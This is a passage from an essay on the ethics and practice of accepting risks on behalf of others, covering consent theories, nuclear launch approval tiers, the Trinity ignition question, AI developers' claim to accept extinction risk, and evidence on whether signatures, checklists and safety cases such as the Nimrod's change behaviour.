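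Medical approval also usually depends on the same patient taking the risk and getting the benefit, after a doctor has explained both. The FDA treats exceptions separately, such as Elevidys, where parents consented for their sons, and opioids, where the agency counts harm to other people because some pills reach those who have no prescription. Patients could refuse natalizumab, but when an AI company writes that a model's benefits outweigh its risks, many of the people at risk may never use the model, and nobody has asked for their consent.

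## Accepting risks for people who have not agreed to them

A family living under a drone route can't refuse the drones the way a patient can refuse a drug. When the imaginary company's operations director signs to accept the battery risk, she commits herself and her employer. But the people under the route haven't agreed to the risk, and most will never hear that she signed.

Those people are in different positions. A technician who test-flies the batteries knows the danger and took the job anyway. A customer in the suburb gets her parcels sooner, but nobody asked her whether that was worth the risk. Her neighbour, who never orders anything, bears the risk and the noise without the benefit. Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, suggests sorting people by whether they face the risk, benefit from it or decide on it, and then looking for troubling combinations of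 these roles. The drone company has an obvious one, because its director decides on the risk and benefits from it but may live too far from the route to face it.

The procedures in earlier sections give astronauts and soldiers a representative, but they give none to passengers or bystanders. Yet a society that never put anyone at risk without permission would have no cars or power stations. Philosophers have proposed several tests for when it is acceptable to put people at risk without their permission.

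### Ten deaths among ten million

Suppose a government is deciding whether to allow a new petrol additive. It would save each of the country's ten million people £20 and give each a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of fatal cancer. On average, ten people would die. The chance that nobody would die is about 1 in 22,000.

One approach is to compare the total benefit with the total risk. At £2 million per death, the figure used earlier for the chemical plant, ten deaths count as £20 million against a benefit of £200 million, so by this measure the government should allow the additive. But the comparison leaves out who gains and who loses, and the answer would be the same if the oil refiners kept the whole £200 million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) gives another example, a choice between exposing one person to a 90% chance of death and exposing a hundred people to a 1% chance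 each. The first option has fewer expected deaths (0.9 against 1), so anyone who only minimises the total must choose it, however unfair it is to that one person.

Limits on individual risk partly answer this objection. HSE has its inspectors consider the hypothetical person at greatest risk, who may be outside the site. But a limit only caps that person's risk, and they may still get nothing in return for bearing it.

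A second approach is to require consent. If everybody must actually agree, any one of the ten million can veto the additive, and anyone in a town can stop everyone else from driving through it. Some philosophers therefore ask what people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. John Harsanyi thought they would choose whatever had the best expected result, which allows the additive and returns to adding up benefits and harms. John Rawls thought they would make the worst position as good as possible. That rule would forbid the additive, since the worst position is to die of cancer for the sake of other people's £20, but Rawls meant it for the basic institutions of a society, not for decisions about individual products.

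Robert Nozick believed that individuals have rights nobody may override for the general good. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights still counts as violating them. He saw no natural cut-off, because stealing even a penny violates a right. He considered letting people impose risks if they compensate those they harm, but he worried that people would live in fear even if they expected to be paid.

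The additive example shows a more basic difficulty with compensation. The dead can't receive it, and a cancer caused by the additive looks like any other, so the government wouldn't know which ten families to pay. It could pay everyone £2 in advance, but it would be setting the price of the risk without asking them. Payment can also come very late. New Mexicans who lived under the fallout from the first atomic test, in 1945, became eligible for federal compensation in 2025.

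Sven Ove Hansson, whose classification of roles appears above, offers what seems the most practical answer. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) and later work, he presumes that nobody may put another person at risk, then allows exceptions for fair exchange. One person may drive past another's house because the other may do the same. People can also exchange different kinds of risk, so someone who never drives might accept the risk from traffic in return for electricity from a plant that puts drivers at risk. The whole system has to be equitable and benefit each person exposed.

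The additive passes this test if everyone shares the savings and fails it if the refiners keep them. The test is weak because somebody has to judge the whole system, and a firm that imposes a one-sided risk can always claim that the people who bear it gain elsewhere. The drone company, for example, could tell the neighbour that she benefits from living in a country where businesses are free to experiment. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, complained that attempts to say which risks are compatible with people's rights had not got beyond "philosophical sketches".

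### Justifying a risk to each person

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism holds that an action is right only if one could justify it to every person it affects. Contractualists compare people's complaints one at a time and do not add them up. They would save one person from death rather than spare any number of people a headache.

This seems clear enough when the outcomes are certain, but with risks the answer depends on when the complaints are judged. If they are judged after the outcome, somebody has almost certainly died so that others could save £20, and that person's complaint is far stronger than anyone else's. That makes the additive wrong, but the same reasoning would make nearly every road and building site wrong too.

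Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, judges people's complaints before the outcome is known. James Lenman had defended a similar approach in 2008. Before the additive goes on sale, each person's complaint is about a one-in-a-million chance of death. Avoiding that risk is worth about £2 on the figures above, so a £20 benefit outweighs it. Frick's example is a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. The other would give each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death. A parent who thought only of their own child would probably choose the second. Since that holds for every child, Frick argues that the choice is justifiable to each of them, even though about 1,000 will die. Scanlon later changed his position and credited Frick.

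Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, finds this argument seductive but rejects it. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, 25 of them made of extra-heavy glass. An onlooker must choose between one shot at the weak box, which will kill the person inside, and a shot at each of the other 25, which will disfigure their occupants but leave them with lives nearly as good as before. If the onlooker can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists say to spare her. If the boxes are opaque, nobody knows who is in the weak one, so each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being killed by the single shot, against a 25 in 26 chance of being disfigured otherwise. On Rüger's numbers, the single shot gives each hostage better prospects, so Frick's view favours killing whoever is in the weak box. Rüger can't see why making the glass opaque should change what the onlooker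 ought to do.

The additive could raise the same problem. Suppose it is harmless to nearly everyone but kills the ten people who carry a certain gene. While nobody knows who they are, each of the ten million has only a tiny complaint, so Frick's view allows the additive. The view would no longer allow it once a laboratory identified the ten, which gives a company a reason not to run the test. Frick replies that one need only spend a justifiable amount on finding out, so a company at least can't skip a cheap test and plead ignorance.

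Real risks are also rarely spread so evenly. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* considers routine activities that expose people to different levels of risk, so nobody can split the decision into identical private gambles as Frick does with the vaccines. Benefits can be uneven too. If 10,000 shareholders kept the refiners' £200 million, a ban would cost each of them £20,000 and spare each resident a risk worth £2. Comparing complaints one at a time then seems to favour the shareholders, an odd result for a theory meant to protect individuals.

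Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, concludes that many contractualist principles are aggregation "by a different name", and that the rest would forbid almost everything people do if applied to ordinary life. The additive example supports her conclusion fairly well. Contractualism gives the same answer as the original sum if the additive is judged beforehand, and bans it if it is judged afterwards. Hansson's test is vaguer than either version, but it is based on what an official most needs to know, which is how the people at risk benefit.

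### What people say they will accept

Officials could also try to find out how much risk people are willing to bear. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) describes doing this by surveying people or by studying statistics on the risks they already live with.

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr assumed that society had found acceptable balances between benefit and risk by trial and error. He compared activities by their deaths per hour of exposure and concluded that people accept voluntary risks, such as skiing, that are about a thousand times greater than the involuntary risks they accept, such as those from electric power.

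The assumption is doubtful. People may live beside a dangerous factory because they can't afford to move or had no way to stop it, yet they would appear in the statistics as having accepted the risk. Skiing also differs from electric power in many ways besides being voluntary.

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues instead asked members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their spouses to rate 30 activities and technologies. Half of the judgements were that an activity should be safer, 40% that its risk was about right and 10% that it could be riskier (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016, *What makes risk acceptable?*). If Starr's assumption had been correct, most answers should have been "about right". Whether a risk was voluntary was one of several things that mattered, along with how much people dreaded it and how well they thought anyone understood it.

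Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the study online in 2013 with 75 Americans. This time participants judged the risk acceptable in two-thirds of cases and wanted the activity to be safer in only a quarter. That is closer to what Starr would have predicted, although many of the activities had become safer since 1978. Some answers were hard to explain by any rule. People rated handguns the most dangerous item on the list but thought the risk roughly acceptable, while they wanted cars to be about five to eight times safer. They also tended to rate voluntary risks as ones they could control (the correlation was 0.8), so it is hard to tell whether they cared about choice or control.

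Both samples were small or unrepresentative. Still, neither study supports a factor of 1,000 as a rule for regulators, and HSE's limit for the public is only ten times stricter than its limit for workers. Even a reliable average wouldn't settle the ethical question, since the neighbour under the drones hasn't agreed to a risk just because most people in a survey would.

### Substitutes for consent

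Governments can't ask ten million people one by one, so they use procedures that stand in for consent. The public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor sat for 340 days, and objectors could question the evidence, but the inspector could only advise ministers, who made the decision. Finland gives the people nearby more power, because a town can refuse to host a nuclear facility. The council of Eurajoki voted in 2000 to accept a repository for spent fuel. However, Eurajoki gets tax revenue from its nuclear plants, and the next town along the coast had no vote.

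Elected officials represent more people, and voters can remove them. The United States sends some decisions about launching nuclear material into space to the White House for roughly this reason. Some spacecraft carry plutonium for heat and electricity, and an explosion at launch or an accidental re-entry could scatter it. *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems*, a presidential memorandum from August 2019, sorts launches into three tiers.

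| Tier | Which launches | Who authorises a federal launch |
|---|---|---|
| I | Radioactive material up to 100,000 times the "A2" quantity | Head of the agency sponsoring the mission |
| II | More material than that; or a chance of at least 1 in 1,000,000 of an accident that gives any member of the public 5 to 25 rem; or a reactor that uses low-enriched uranium | Head of the sponsoring agency, after an outside review |
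| III | A chance of at least 1 in 1,000,000 of an accident that gives any member of the public more than 25 rem; or a reactor that uses any other nuclear fuel | The president, or for non-defence missions the director of the White House science office |

A2 is a reference quantity that the International Atomic Energy Agency sets for each radioactive substance. A rem is a unit of radiation dose. Twenty-five rem is about what the average person in Britain receives in a century. Under the assumption that British nuclear inspectors use, that dose would add about 1.25 percentage points to someone's risk of dying of cancer.

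So a launch in the highest tier doesn't always need the president's approval. The science director may authorise a civilian mission without referring it to the president, and the transportation secretary licenses commercial launches in every tier. But the threshold for sending a decision upwards is cautious. Under separate guidelines in the memorandum, planners should keep the chance of a dose above 25 rem to at most 1 in 100,000, of 5 to 25 rem to 1 in 10,000, and of 0.025 to 5 rem to 1 in 100. A launch can still go to the White House when its chance of causing a dose above 25 rem is a tenth of the guideline limit.

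The tiers depend on the chance that at least one person receives a given dose. An accident that would give one person 30 rem therefore counts the same as an equally likely accident that would give 10,000 people that dose, although the safety report must estimate how many people might receive more than 5 rem.

For the upper two tiers, a board with members from several departments checks the quality of the safety analysis and looks for gaps, but does not repeat the work. AIP notes that the board is permanent, whereas the government used to assemble a new panel for each mission. Nobody on the board represents the people under the flight path, many of whom may live in other countries and can't vote for the president. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a reactor aboard, Kosmos 954, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris there. The Soviet Union later paid C$3 million, about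 half of what Canada had claimed.

The United States now plans to launch reactors of its own. In April 2026 the White House (2026) told NASA to have one for the Moon's surface ready to launch by 2030 and told agencies to look for "efficiencies" in safety analysis and launch approval. The White House's *The National Space Transportation Policy* (2026), issued that August, kept the tiers. NASA plans to launch a nuclear-powered spacecraft, SR-1 Freedom, before the lunar reactor, in late 2028. According to World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations*, it will use HALEU, a fuel that counts as low-enriched because it is enriched to less than 20%. NASA's administrator can authorise the launch of NASA's own reactor unless the safety analysis finds a risk large enough for Tier III.

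### Igniting the atmosphere

A launch accident would harm a limited number of people, but in 1942 physicists working on the atomic bomb considered an accident that would kill everybody. Edward Teller suggested that the heat of the explosion might fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air and start a reaction that would spread around the world. Hans Bethe calculated that the reaction would lose energy faster than it produced it and die out.

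Accounts differ on how much doubt remained. Arthur Compton, a senior scientist on the project, told the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million. Bethe later insisted there had never been any chance. On the eve of the Trinity test in July 1945, Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, apparently as a joke. A report by Teller and two colleagues, dated a year after the test, found a runaway reaction unlikely but recommended more work, because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

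With 2.3 billion people alive, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone comes to about 6,900 expected deaths. The usual criteria handle this risk badly. Each person's risk would have been the same three in a million, well inside HSE's yearly limit for the public. A contractualist who judged beforehand would find that each person had only a small complaint. One who judged afterwards might be even less troubled, because the test would very probably have ignited nothing, while the additive is almost certain to kill somebody. Contractualists also have trouble counting the future people who would never be born. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* argues that contractualism favours giving to the Against Malaria Foundation over reducing the risk of human extinction.

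It is hard to think of an authority that could have accepted Compton's three-in-a-million risk. President Truman was elected as vice president by a country with about 6% of the world's people. Britain's government had agreed to the use of the bomb, but the project was secret from nearly everyone else, including most of Congress. All the world's governments, voting together, would have had a better claim to accept the risk, but they could not have represented later generations either, and holding the vote would have revealed the bomb to Japan.

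The best defence of the scientists is that they thought they had shown the accident could not happen, so they didn't think they were accepting this risk. That is probably the right standard for a danger to everybody, but it depends on the calculation being correct, and physicists from the same laboratory later made a serious mistake. In 1954 they expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. The fallout reached Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, none of whom had agreed to the risk.

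### Whether AI developers may accept the risk for everyone

In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but their companies continued to build more capable models. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has compared this to playing Russian roulette with everyone else's lives without their consent. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a ban on developing AI that surpasses humans at nearly everything until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in".

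The demand for public support concerns whether a developer has the right to accept the risk, whatever its size. Even a developer that estimated the risk accurately would be deciding for people who had not authorised it to. Most of the tests above go against the developer. It decides and profits, while people who never use its models share the danger. After human extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. The developer also fails the test of fair exchange, since a farmer in Kenya cannot impose a comparable risk on a laboratory in San Francisco and would be unlikely to want to.

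Nick Bostrom gives the strongest reply in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. About 60 million people die each year, and advanced AI might save many of them, so delay could also mean more deaths. If AI would prevent just 1% of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 600,000 more people die. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 1 in 13,000. Anyone who thinks the risk is several per cent, and that a year of safety work would reduce it noticeably, should therefore want to wait, while someone who expects AI to cure most diseases and thinks a year would change the risk little should not.

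Bostrom's comparison is a good reason to count the harm of waiting, but a surgeon who is right about the odds still needs the patient's permission. People who are dying now have not agreed to a delay either, so neither choice has everyone's consent, which weakens the case for an automatic veto. But it doesn't give the company the right to decide, just as the benefits of cheap petrol don't give refiners the right to decide how many cancers are acceptable.

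An elected government has a better but still incomplete claim to accept these risks. The American president answers to voters in a country with about 4% of the world's population, and might be as eager as any company to win a race. But a government can hold hearings, negotiate with other governments and be voted out. It also already makes the final decision on some launches that would endanger far fewer people.

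## Whether signing changes conduct or only produces paper

Signing for a risk protects the people exposed to it only if it changes what the signer does. People who must sign may examine the risk more closely, but they may also put the effort into protecting themselves.

Suppose the operations director of the imaginary drone company learns that she will have to sign the battery acceptance. If signing makes her more careful, she will ask why the engineers did all their bench tests in a warm room, and perhaps delay the launch until they have also tested in a cold one. If it makes her defensive, she will order a 300-page report from a consultant, get a letter of assurance from the battery supplier and have every engineer sign for a part of the work.

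Signing may make people more careful or only more frightened. Both reactions produce more paperwork, so a thick file doesn't show which one occurred. A rise in refusals would also be weak evidence, because a frightened signer may turn down risks worth taking. But if signing makes people careful, they should find and fix hazards that would otherwise have stayed in the design, and over many projects fewer people should get hurt.

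No published study appears to have measured whether risk-acceptance signatures prevent major accidents, and such a study would be very hard to carry out. If one programme in 1,000 had a major accident each year and signatures halved that rate, researchers would need about 47,000 programme-years with signatures and another 47,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The available evidence mostly comes from laboratories, company accounts, banks and hospitals.

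### Explaining a decision to a stranger

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed research on how people's judgements change when they expect to explain them. Accountability sometimes reduced a bias, sometimes had no effect and sometimes made the bias worse. It helped most when people learned, before forming an opinion, that they would answer to an audience that was well informed, wanted accuracy, had a legitimate reason to ask and had not revealed its own views.

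The effect of accountability depends a good deal on when people learn they will be held to it. In an experiment Philip Tetlock published in 1983, participants read the evidence in a murder case. Those who expected to keep their opinions private gave too much weight to whatever they read first. Those who knew before reading that they would have to justify their opinions did not, but those who found out only after reading were still biased. An official who first sees a safety file on the day of signing is in much the same position as that last group.

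When people know what their audience thinks, the easiest course is to agree. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting in which advertising agency staff judged copy. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise the information most acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgement. This is discouraging for risk acceptance, because anyone who signs for a late project usually knows which answer the organisation wants.

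Researchers also distinguish process accountability, where people answer for how they decided, from outcome accountability, where they answer for the result. In a 1992 study by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, students decided how much more money to put into a product that had already disappointed. Those who expected others to judge their reasoning put in less than those who expected others to judge the result. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) lists other benefits of process accountability, including more realistic probability estimates and a more thorough search for information.

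They also doubt that these results carry over to real organisations. Experimenters rarely told participants what a good process was, so participants had to think of every objection someone might raise. A company usually has a written procedure, which its staff can follow without much thought. The experimenters also tended to treat the process groups with more respect, for example by interviewing them about their views, while some people in the outcome groups just got a bonus for being right.

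Tetlock and Mellers warn in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* that process accountability can turn into "bureaucratic rituals". But people can also cheat when they are judged on outcomes. Managers at the food company Heinz, who got a bonus only if their division's earnings rose, shifted the dates of shipments and paid for services they had not yet received.

The best test of the two approaches outside a short laboratory session is a ten-month forecasting tournament whose organisers randomly assigned more than 1,000 participants to different kinds of accountability. Forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for their methods, but those who answered for their methods shared more useful knowledge. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* concludes that the two kinds of accountability complement each other.

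Unlike forecasters, who learn within months whether they were right, someone who accepts a one-in-a-million risk may never find out. Organisations can still check the smaller predictions in a risk acceptance. For example, the drone company's estimate of one battery fire per million flights looked wrong within seven weeks.

### Signing at the top of the form

In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar and three colleagues reported that people are more honest if they sign a form before filling it in. In one laboratory experiment, 101 people solved puzzles for $1 each and then reported their own scores. 79% of those who signed at the bottom of the form exaggerated, compared with 37% of those who signed at the top. In a field experiment with 13,488 car insurance policies, customers who signed first reported driving 10% more miles, which could raise their premiums.

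Governments liked the idea of putting the signature at the top of a form, which cost almost nothing. BuzzFeed News reported that the US tax agency credited a trial of it with bringing in an extra $1.6 million from government vendors. But the trial compared a signature at the top with no signature, so it did not test whether the position of a signature matters.

*Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) found no effect of signing first in six studies with 5,794 people. One study repeated the puzzle experiment with 1,235 participants. The research team, which included all five of the original researchers, also noticed that the average odometer readings of the two groups of insurance customers had differed by about 15,000 miles before the field experiment began.

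The following year Data Colada, a blog by three behavioural scientists, published strong evidence that somebody had fabricated the insurance data. Customers were as likely to have driven 40,000 miles as 10,000, and none had driven more than 50,000. Thousands of people had supposedly written their mileage by hand, with no tendency to round it. Half of the earlier readings were near copies of the other half, in a different font. The journal retracted the paper in September 2021. *Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023) then showed that somebody had apparently moved participants between groups in the puzzle experiment too.

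None of this shows whether signing is better than not signing, as Kristal and colleagues point out. Studies of honesty oaths address that question more directly. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* tested 21 oaths on 21,506 people who played a tax game for money. Ten of the oaths raised compliance, by 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. According to *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, an earlier version of the study, neither experts nor laypeople could predict which would work best. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, the share of dishonest messages fell from 56% to 41% when future managers were offered an oath to sign, but a difference that large could fairly easily be due to chance. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found only a small average effect, and in one of its studies the oath made people less honest.

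A well-worded promise probably makes some people a little more honest, but most officials who accept a risk believe what they sign. The manager who approved the waiver for Challenger's booster joint thought that both seals would usually work, and swearing an oath would not have corrected that belief.

### Executives and bankers

The largest experiment in compulsory signing is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of every company listed in the United States to personally certify the company's accounts. An officer who wilfully certifies false accounts can go to prison for up to 20 years.

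The threat worried at least one executive. Weston Smith, chief financial officer of the hospital company HealthSouth, testified that he had wanted to leave in August 2002 rather than certify accounts he knew were false. He signed anyway and went to the authorities about seven months later. Smith and four other former chief financial officers of the company pleaded guilty. A jury acquitted the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, who said his subordinates had deceived him.

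A 2008 study by Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys compared companies' accounts from before and after the Act. Before it, executives who wanted to flatter their profits often did so through accounting judgements, such as underestimating how many customers would fail to pay. After 2002 this became less common, and executives more often flattered profits through real business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Those decisions can do a company more harm, but an executive can truthfully certify the resulting accounts.

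This fits the defensive hypothesis rather well, because the executives seem to have changed the conduct their signatures covered and reached the same profit another way. Still, a comparison of two periods can't isolate the effect of signing. The Act also created a new regulator for auditors and required companies to check their financial controls, and the scandals alone would have made executives more cautious.

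Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016, gives each senior manager a written statement of what they are responsible for. Regulators can punish a manager who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in that area. When the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, evaluated the regime in 2020, about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. These firms were answering their own regulator, and there was no comparison group, so the survey mainly shows that few firms objected to the regime strongly enough to tell the regulator.

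### Defensive managers and doctors

In a study published in 2019, Florian Artinger, Sabrina Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer asked 950 managers in a public administration about their ten most important decisions of the past year. On average, the managers said they had made about a quarter of these decisions defensively, choosing an option that was safer for themselves over the one they thought best for the organisation. People may be reluctant to admit this, so the true share could be higher.

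A 2005 survey by David Studdert and colleagues found that 93% of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in frequently sued specialties said they practised defensive medicine, for example by ordering tests that patients didn't need. But the survey took place during a crisis over insurance premiums, which gave doctors a reason to exaggerate, and it did not measure how much unnecessary care they provided.

In a 2019 study, the economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber measured defensive medicine better. For decades, American soldiers on active duty could not sue over careless treatment at military hospitals, but their families could. Frakes and Gruber estimated that this immunity reduced spending on hospital care by about 5%, with no measurable harm to patients. Defensive medicine looks real but much less important than the 93% figure suggests.

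The comparison also suggests that the threat of a lawsuit did little to make these doctors safer, at least in ways that showed up in the patients' records. Lawsuits usually follow bad outcomes, however well the doctor reasoned, so they resemble the kind of accountability that does worst in laboratory studies. But doctors who treat both groups may form the same careful habits with everyone, and the study would then miss some of the threat's benefit.

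### Checklists in the operating theatre

Surgical checklists are a closer match for a readiness review. Before an operation, the team confirms aloud details such as the patient's identity, the surgical site and whether the patient has had antibiotics, and someone then ticks them off.

In 2009 Atul Gawande's team, with Alex Haynes as lead author, reported what happened when eight hospitals around the world introduced a surgical checklist. The death rate fell from 1.5% across 3,733 operations before the checklist to 0.8% across 3,955 afterwards, and the rate of major complications fell from 11% to 7%. The study had no control group, so something else may have improved at the same time, and staff knew that researchers were watching.

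Ontario then told all its hospitals to use a checklist and publish how often they complied. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues studied 101 of these hospitals, comparing more than 100,000 operations before the change with a similar number after it. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results are compatible with a fall of up to 20%, but hardly with the fall of nearly half seen in the eight hospitals.

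Ontario's hospitals reported that they used the surgical checklist almost every time. Shauna Levy and colleagues showed in 2012 that such reports can be unreliable. They watched 142 operations at a Texas children's hospital that had recorded full compliance with the pre-incision part of the checklist. The teams carried out an average of 4 of the 13 items in that part, and no team completed them all.

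Checklists may work better when hospitals introduce them properly. In a 2015 study, Arvid Haugen and colleagues randomised the order in which surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals began using one. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths also fell, but that could have been chance. The study has the strongest design of the four, and it suggests that a checklist can change what a team does. The Texas observations show that staff can also complete the record while skipping most of the work, and managers who read only the record can't tell whether the work was done.

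### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, refuelled in the air over Afghanistan. Eleven minutes later the crew received a fire warning. They turned towards Kandahar, but the aircraft exploded a few minutes later, killing all 14 people aboard, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The fire had started in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic extinguisher.

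The defence secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation lawyer, to find out why. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), traced the fire to decisions made over decades. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and touched a duct carrying very hot air. The manufacturer had fitted the first such duct in about 1969, added another in about 1979 and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. Each change made it easier for fuel to reach a hot surface.

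The RAF had recently had a good opportunity to notice this, when the Nimrod's safety case was prepared between 2001 and 2005 to meet new rules for military aircraft. BAE Systems, the manufacturer's successor, did most of the analysis, a project team at the Ministry of Defence finished it, and the technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called the result "a lamentable job from start to finish".

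BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including H73, the risk of fire from the hot duct. At handover meetings in 2004 the company gave the impression that it had finished, and deliberately didn't mention how many hazards were still open. QinetiQ agreed to the sign-off without having read any of the company's reports. The ministry's team hadn't read them carefully either, and had put a fairly junior person in charge. The team signed, and later rated H73 "tolerable".

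Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Nobody at the Nimrods' base had helped to write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which should have prompted someone to review hazard H73.

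The signatures probably made matters worse, because without a signed safety case someone might have wondered whether anyone had checked the work. The ministry's team could rely on QinetiQ's agreement, and QinetiQ on BAE Systems' assurances, so three organisations endorsed work that none of them had properly checked.

Everyone involved assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because Nimrods had flown for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the RAF had flown them with permanent refuelling equipment for only about half of that time and had used them much more heavily since the late 1990s. The ministry was also trying to cut its support costs by 20% in five years. A former senior officer told the inquiry that by 2004 "you had to be on top of your budget" to get ahead.

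Haddon-Cave criticised ten people by name: three from BAE Systems, three from the project team, two from QinetiQ and two senior officers who had presided over the cuts. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems apologised "unreservedly" for failing to follow its own procedures. In a statement that December, Haddon-Cave welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations (*Nimrod Review*, 2009). The ministry set up an independent regulator for military flying and introduced its system of duty holders.

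Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's purchasing arm, credits the inquiry with far-reaching improvements, but it is not a neutral judge. Some independent evidence supports its view. In 2016 the RAF found serious wiring faults in its Sentry radar aircraft and effectively grounded the fleet, so someone was willing to stop flying before an accident. But Aerossurance reports that speakers at a 2017 seminar were still worried about poor wiring maintenance and flammable insulation on the same aircraft.

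A single crash can show how sign-off fails, but not how often it fails. Nobody holds a public inquiry when a careless safety case leads to no accident, or when a careful one prevents a fire. Haddon-Cave also wrote knowing which hazard had mattered. His claim that a competent safety case would have saved the aircraft is still convincing, because H73 was already on the list and somebody only had to examine it.

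### Safety on paper

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, described a similar problem long before the crash. In *The Audit Society* (1997), he argued that auditors often can't judge complicated work directly, so they check the organisation's system for controlling it. Organisations respond by building systems that are easy to audit. A hospital or an air force can then pass every audit while the quality of its work stays the same or gets worse. In *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), Power added that professionals were increasingly managing the risk to their own reputations and hedging their opinions to avoid blame.

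A case from South Wales shows how inaccurately a document can describe the work it covers. In 2005 a butcher's contaminated meat caused an outbreak of *E. coli* that killed a five-year-old boy. The butcher had the written food-safety plan that the rules required. According to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the plan contained false statements, including that meat cooled faster than is physically possible. Inspectors missed these faults.

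Drew Rae and David Provan, safety researchers at Griffith University, separate "safety work" from "the safety of work" in a 2019 paper. Safety work is the meetings, forms, audits and risk assessments that organisations carry out in the name of safety. The safety of work is whether people get hurt. They argue that an organisation may keep doing safety work even if it prevents no injuries, because it has other uses, such as reassuring managers and satisfying regulators. Their paper is mostly theoretical and doesn't estimate how much safety work is useless. Justified reassurance also has some value, since passengers and investors can't inspect an aircraft themselves.

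Haddon-Cave agrees with much of this criticism but calls safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He found many military ones long, obscure and padded to justify consultants' fees, and thought they were becoming dangerous because they gave people false reassurance. He wanted to rename them "risk cases", keep them short, and have the people who fly and maintain an aircraft help write them. He also recommends an article by Tim Kelly, a safety-case specialist at the University of York, who warned against "apologetic" safety cases, which explain away a fault to avoid redesigning the product.

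The advice was not new, which weakens this defence. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash had already criticised safety cases for needless detail, dependence on consultants and audits that followed paper trails. The Nimrod's safety case was being prepared when he reported in 2001, and it had the same faults. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that this first safety case cost about £400,000 and that, after it was criticised, consultants' fees for a second came to more than £3 million.

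Nancy Leveson, whose work on missile accidents appears earlier, offered the explanation in 2011 that people whose job is to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She would rather have engineers try to show that it is unsafe. This would be a bigger improvement than shortening the document, and it is compatible with safety cases, since a good one could record the attempts to prove it wrong.

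### What a signer needs

A signer who can't refuse can do little except prepare a defence. Even the formal power to refuse isn't enough if the launch date has already been announced, which is one reason to involve the signer early. Tetlock's murder-case experiment gives another reason.

The signer also needs to see the evidence, not just other people's assurances. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, which failed and locked many of them out. Carlos Abarca, the bank's chief information officer, had relied on a letter from the supplier about its readiness. Much of the letter described what the supplier expected to have ready, not what it had tested. In 2023 regulators fined him £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to supervise the supplier. The case suggests that regulators can at least punish an individual for the right mistake,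 in this case accepting a weak assurance, and not simply for the failure that followed. It is unknown whether other bank managers now read such letters more carefully.

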